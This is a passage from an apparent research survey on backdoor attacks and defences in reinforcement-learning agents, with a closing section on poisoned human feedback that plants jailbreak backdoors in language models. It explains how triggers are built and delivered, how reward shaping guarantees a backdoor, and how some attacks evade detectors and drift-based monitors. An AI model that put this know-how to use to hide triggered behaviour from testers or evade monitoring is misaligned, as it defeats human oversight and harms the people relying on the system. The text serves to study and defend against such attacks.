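The trigger also has to reach the agent. In many papers, the attacker can edit observations directly. In the threat model of *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), for example, the agent perceives $s_t+f(s_0,\dots,s_t)$, where $f$ is the attacker's trigger function, while the environment continues from the true state $s_t$. *PNAct* (2025) also considers an attacker who changes the environment. Sending a trigger through the environment can be slow. If an opponent in a game sent a 512-bit signature by choosing among eight recognisable moves at each step, the signature would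 take 171 steps, and the agent would need enough memory to assemble it.

The attacker may also want to hide the damage, although the definition of undetectability does not require this. Suppose the total return of an episode always lies between 0 and $R$, and the trigger lowers its average by a fraction $p$ of $R$. An observer can draw a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and $R$ and raise an alarm if the return falls below it. The probability of an alarm is exactly $p$ higher in triggered episodes. With $p = 5\%$, the observer therefore has an advantage of 5% from one episode, and more from repeated use. Only harm that the reward does not measure, such as steering a delivery robot past a particular house without delaying it, can escape this test.

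### TrojDRL and BACKDOORL

In 2019, Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues introduced TrojDRL, one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. They placed a small patch in the corner of some Atari screens during training. When the patch was present, the agent received a reward of +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other.

*BACKDOORL* (2021) removed the need to edit observations by using a sequence of the opponent's moves in a two-player game as the trigger. The attacker hand-writes a victim policy that switches from winning to losing when it sees those moves, records its games, and trains a network to imitate it. After the moves end, the network has to remember that it saw the trigger, so the attack directly addresses harm that unfolds over many steps.

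In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated this attack in three games between simulated bodies. The opponent activated the backdoor with moves that the game allows, which reduced the victim's win rate from 48.7% to 18.3% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, from 33.0% to 15.9% in sumo wrestling, and from 49.9% to 18.8% in a race between ant-like robots.

### What SleeperNets guarantees

A fixed bonus for the target action does not always plant a backdoor. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves this with two small environments. In one, the agent does better by skipping the target action, accepting the penalty, and collecting larger rewards later. In the other, the agent takes a slow route to collect more bonuses, so it performs poorly at its real task. Increasing the bonus fixes neither problem.

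Their solution is to make the altered reward depend on what follows. If $a^+$ is the target action and $s'$ is the next state, the reward in a triggered state becomes

$$r'=\mathbb 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. Suppose that a car can brake, which leads to a state worth 50, or swerve, which leads to a state worth 10. The attacker wants it to swerve. With $\gamma=0.99$, the altered rewards are −49.5 for braking and −8.9 for swerving. Adding the discounted value of the next state gives a total of 0 for braking and 1 for swerving. The agent therefore learns to swerve, whatever the consequences. A matching correction one step earlier ensures that the agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding triggered states.

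Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the altered environment always takes the target action in triggered states and remains optimal for the original task in all other states. However, deep reinforcement learning may never reach an optimal policy. The theorem also assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the true values, which in practice the attack estimates from completed episodes. The theorem defines stealth as equal value in the original environment, so it does not limit what a tester could learn from the weights or from watching which of several equally good actions the agent prefers.

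The experiments used PPO, a standard training algorithm, in six environments. The table gives average results in per cent. The success columns show how often the agent chose the target action on triggered observations. The last column shows the SleeperNets agent's return without a trigger as a percentage of the return of an agent trained without poisoning, capped at 100.

| Environment | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | BadRL success | SleeperNets return |
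|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100 | 57.2 | 0.2 | 99.0 |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100 | 86.7 | 70.6 | 96.5 |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 100 | 97.5 | 38.8 | 100 |
| Car Racing | 100 | 73.0 | 44.1 | 97.0 |
| Breakout | 100 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Qbert | 100 | 98.4 | 47.2 | 100 |

BadRL, a later attack, selects the states where the target action does the most harm. Rathbun and colleagues let both older attacks change only observations and rewards, and gave BadRL a hand-made trigger, so the comparison does not show either attack at full strength. SleeperNets needed very little poisoning, as little as 0.001% of observations in Breakout.

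The return figures are weak evidence of stealth, even as Rathbun and colleagues define it. The result for Safety Car has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and they trained only three agents per setting. The success rate is also of little use for judging harm over time. To measure it, they recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation and checked which action the agent would choose. The agent did not carry out these actions, so the test did not show their consequences.

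### Backdoors added through a library or after training

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, propose two attacks for an attacker who has no access to the training run. One of them, TrojanentRL, is hidden in the software library component that stores the agent's recent experience. Every agent trained with the library acquires the backdoor, and a client who retrains the agent with the same library plants it again.

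InfrectroRL changes the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data. It modifies one unit in each layer to form a path from the trigger pixels to the target action. In tests on six Atari games, agents chose the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered cases, and the trigger reduced their return by 73% to 100%. Without a trigger, they kept their full performance in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but only 85% of it in Qbert and 87% in Seaquest.

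TrojDRL's success rate in Breakout was 27% in this study, compared with 99.8% in the *SleeperNets* experiments. Vyas and colleagues counted actions in episodes played with the trigger, while Rathbun and colleagues tested recorded observations, and the agents were trained differently. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

SHINE and BIRD, two existing defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy, both failed against InfrectroRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SHINE restored an agent backdoored with TrojDRL to 20.9 but left the InfrectroRL agent at −20.4. In Breakout, the TrojDRL agent scored 330 after SHINE and the InfrectroRL agent scored 5.

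This is detector evasion, and the construction suggests a detector. The first unit on the hidden path must respond only to the trigger, so the attack sets the unit's incoming weights from all other inputs to exactly zero. Ordinary training from random weights would practically never produce a unit with thousands of exact zeros and a few large weights, so a tester with access to the weights could find the unit by counting zeros. An attacker could try to disguise the zeros with small random numbers, but would then need a new argument that the disguise works.

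### A bound on return does not make a backdoor undetectable

Vyas and colleagues also offer what they call a detectability guarantee. They argue that, on clean inputs, the backdoored policy $\pi_b$ earns the same return as a pruned version of the original policy $\pi$, in which the units on the hidden path have been removed. They then bound how much return pruning can cost:

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)|\le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right].$$

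Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta$ limits how much the state transitions differ under the two policies, $B$ measures the size of the removed weights, and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the agent's actions.

A tester can measure many things besides return, and white-box undetectability also covers tests that never run the agent. A policy could satisfy the bound with a difference of zero and still contain the row of zeros described above. A tester who only watches the agent could also notice unusual moves, even if its score is normal.

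The bound is also loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 100. The first term of the bound alone is $19{,}800\,\delta$, so at $\delta=0.01$ the theorem allows a difference of 198. To guarantee a difference below 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00005 or less. The theorem assumes a value of $\delta$ rather than deriving it from the changes to the weights.

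The proof also covers a different change from the one InfrectroRL makes. It removes one input coordinate from every unit in a network with a single hidden layer, whereas the attack takes over one unit and cuts it off from nearly all the inputs. The formula therefore does not bound the effect of the attack's change. Vyas and colleagues note that extending the result to convolutional networks, the usual choice for Atari games, is not straightforward.

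### A provable defence and its assumption about triggers

A client can try to remove the trigger from observations before the agent sees them. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collect a small number of clean observations and find the directions in which the observations vary. These directions span a "safe subspace" $E$. The defence projects each new observation onto $E$ and passes the result to the agent.

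The guarantee assumes that the trigger $f$ lies entirely in the directions perpendicular to $E$. If $P$ is the projection, then

$$P(s+f)=Ps+Pf=Ps,$$

so the trigger disappears. A white square in a corner of the screen that is always black meets this assumption. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) writes out the same condition for an attack on groups of agents. It also requires the backdoored policy to change smoothly with its input, which a policy that checks a digital signature would not do.

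*ORAN-DEFEND* applies the idea to agents that control mobile-phone networks. It reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations, again for triggers in the perpendicular directions.

An attacker can choose a trigger that breaks the assumption. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing brick in Breakout's wall as the trigger. Bricks often disappear in normal play, so the safe subspace includes such changes, but the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible. The projection removed a white-square trigger and restored the agent's performance, but it left the missing brick in place and the agent kept misbehaving. Raising the number of dimensions to 28,000 made little difference.

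The projection can also lower an agent's score when no trigger is present. In a test by Yu and colleagues, it reduced the average Breakout score from 445 to 212. Vyas and colleagues saw no such loss in their test with the white square, so the effect probably depends on how many observations and dimensions the defender uses.

A client who trains the agent from a fixed set of recorded episodes could also certify that the training stays robust when an attacker has corrupted some of the recordings. Wu, Li and colleagues study how to do this in *COPA*. This certification protects against poisoned data but not against a dishonest trainer.

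### Detecting the backdoor from its effects

*PolicyCleanse* looks for triggers in two-player games. The defender trains an opponent with the reward reversed, so that it learns moves that make the suspect agent fail. If the opponent finds such moves, the defender can retrain the agent against them. The search takes a lot of computation and applies only to games with an opponent.

Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of a backdoor in the network's neuron activity instead. They trained one clean and one backdoored agent to cross a grid with rivers of lava. When extra lava squares lined up with a river to form a cross, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. Without the cross, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time. The detector recorded the usual range of each neuron's activity during clean episodes and raised an alarm when too many neurons left that range. The best version caught 92%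 of triggered episodes and gave false alarms in 3% of clean ones. These results come from a single backdoored agent that was not trained to keep its activations normal.

BehaviorGuard, the defence of Yu and colleagues, examines the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. If $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at step $t$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean play, the drift score is

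$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

A tiny constant added to $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero. In a game with four actions, the score averages about 2 in clean play. An action whose probability is five standard deviations from its mean adds 12.5 to the score. After five high scores in a row, BehaviorGuard starts overriding the agent. At each step, with probability ½, it replaces the agent's action with the most common action at that point in clean play.

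The table shows average scores in the Atari games and winning rates in per cent in the two-player games.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7 | 18.3 | 47.8 |
| Sumo | 33.0 | 15.9 | 36.6 |

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, assume even less access, using only the agent's observations and actions. They fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes. The model's uncertainty is higher for steps unlike those in the episodes, so high uncertainty suggests that a trigger is present. The method's average AUROC was about 0.86 against both patch triggers and triggers consisting of opponents' moves, where 0.5 is chance.

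PolicyGuard's detection is good but not reliable enough for an automatic switch-off. Against Q-Incept, a 2025 attack, it flagged 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 10% of clean ones. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms.

### Is the drift unavoidable?

Yu and colleagues claim that a backdoor inevitably shifts a policy's action probabilities, even when no trigger is present. If so, undetectable backdoors would be impossible in reinforcement learning, which would make it fundamentally different from classification.

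The claim is false in general, because a signature-based backdoor changes nothing until a valid signature arrives, so its drift before activation is zero. For their tests, Guo and Huang built a simpler case that keeps the original policy unchanged and adds a separate losing policy, which takes over when a condition is met. Several detectors that probe the policy's responses fell to chance level against this design, with AUROC scores between about 0.46 and 0.51.

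Yu and colleagues base their claim on attacks that all train the ordinary task and the backdoor into the same weights. The two tasks interfere with each other, which shows up as drift. The effect on drift scores depends on the attack. TrojDRL spread them more widely than in clean play in Breakout, while BACKDOORL made them unusually concentrated in sumo wrestling. The drift therefore looks more like a result of particular training methods than a general property of backdoors.

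The random-threshold test shows that an attacker who wants to lower the return must change the agent's behaviour once the trigger appears. But that test needs the result of the whole episode, and the change can be small or late. Detection from individual steps is harder, because the attacker can choose losing actions that are common in clean play. PolicyGuard's theory points to this weakness, since with enough data the uncertainty tends to zero for any step drawn from the clean distribution, whatever caused the agent to take it.

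Guo and Huang tested their defence against one attacker who knew about it. The attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the uncertainty at its usual level, then tried to train the agent to take them. The agent did not learn the backdoor with up to 40% of the data poisoned. With more poisoning it did, but it played worse and the uncertainty rose well above normal. They conclude that an attacker cannot achieve effectiveness, clean performance and stealth at the same time.

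Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this attacker could not train such a backdoor by imitation in two games. An attacker who writes the switch by hand does not have to train the backdoor into the original policy and could use a carefully chosen losing policy after activation. Guo and Huang's hard-coded attacks were not designed to keep the uncertainty low. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who minimise drift to future work.

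### Poisoned preferences and rewards

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that an attacker can plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A malicious annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers higher when the word is present, and the language model learns to give them. The word then also triggers harmful answers to requests that were not in the poisoned data.

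Poisoning the reward model was much easier than poisoning the final language model. Mislabelling about 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model unreliable when the secret word was present, but roughly 5% had to be mislabelled for the backdoor to survive both stages of training. The backdoor is replicable. Rando and Tramèr did not study whether someone with the weights could detect it.

Reward attacks on game-playing agents have become harder to spot. SleeperNets may need very large changes to the reward, which a client could find by looking for outliers in the training records. Q-Incept, by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, keeps its reward changes within bounds. Yu and colleagues found that bounded changes weaken defences that look for abnormal rewards. On a scale where 1 means that a defence fully restores the agent's clean performance, BIRD scored 0.64, SHINE 0.72 and BehaviorGuard 1.09.

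Language models can be an easier target for reward attacks than agents in games. If one treats a complete reply as a single action, as the reward model does when scoring it, there are no later rewards to offset the attacker's bonus. The attacker then does not need to cancel future values, as Rathbun and colleagues did, and a simple preference for the wanted answer can be enough.

The same simplicity can help a defender. Human comparisons are usually fixed before the reward model trains on them, so a client can store them and rerun every later step, which is why Kaneko's theorem on poisoned labels can extend to preference data.
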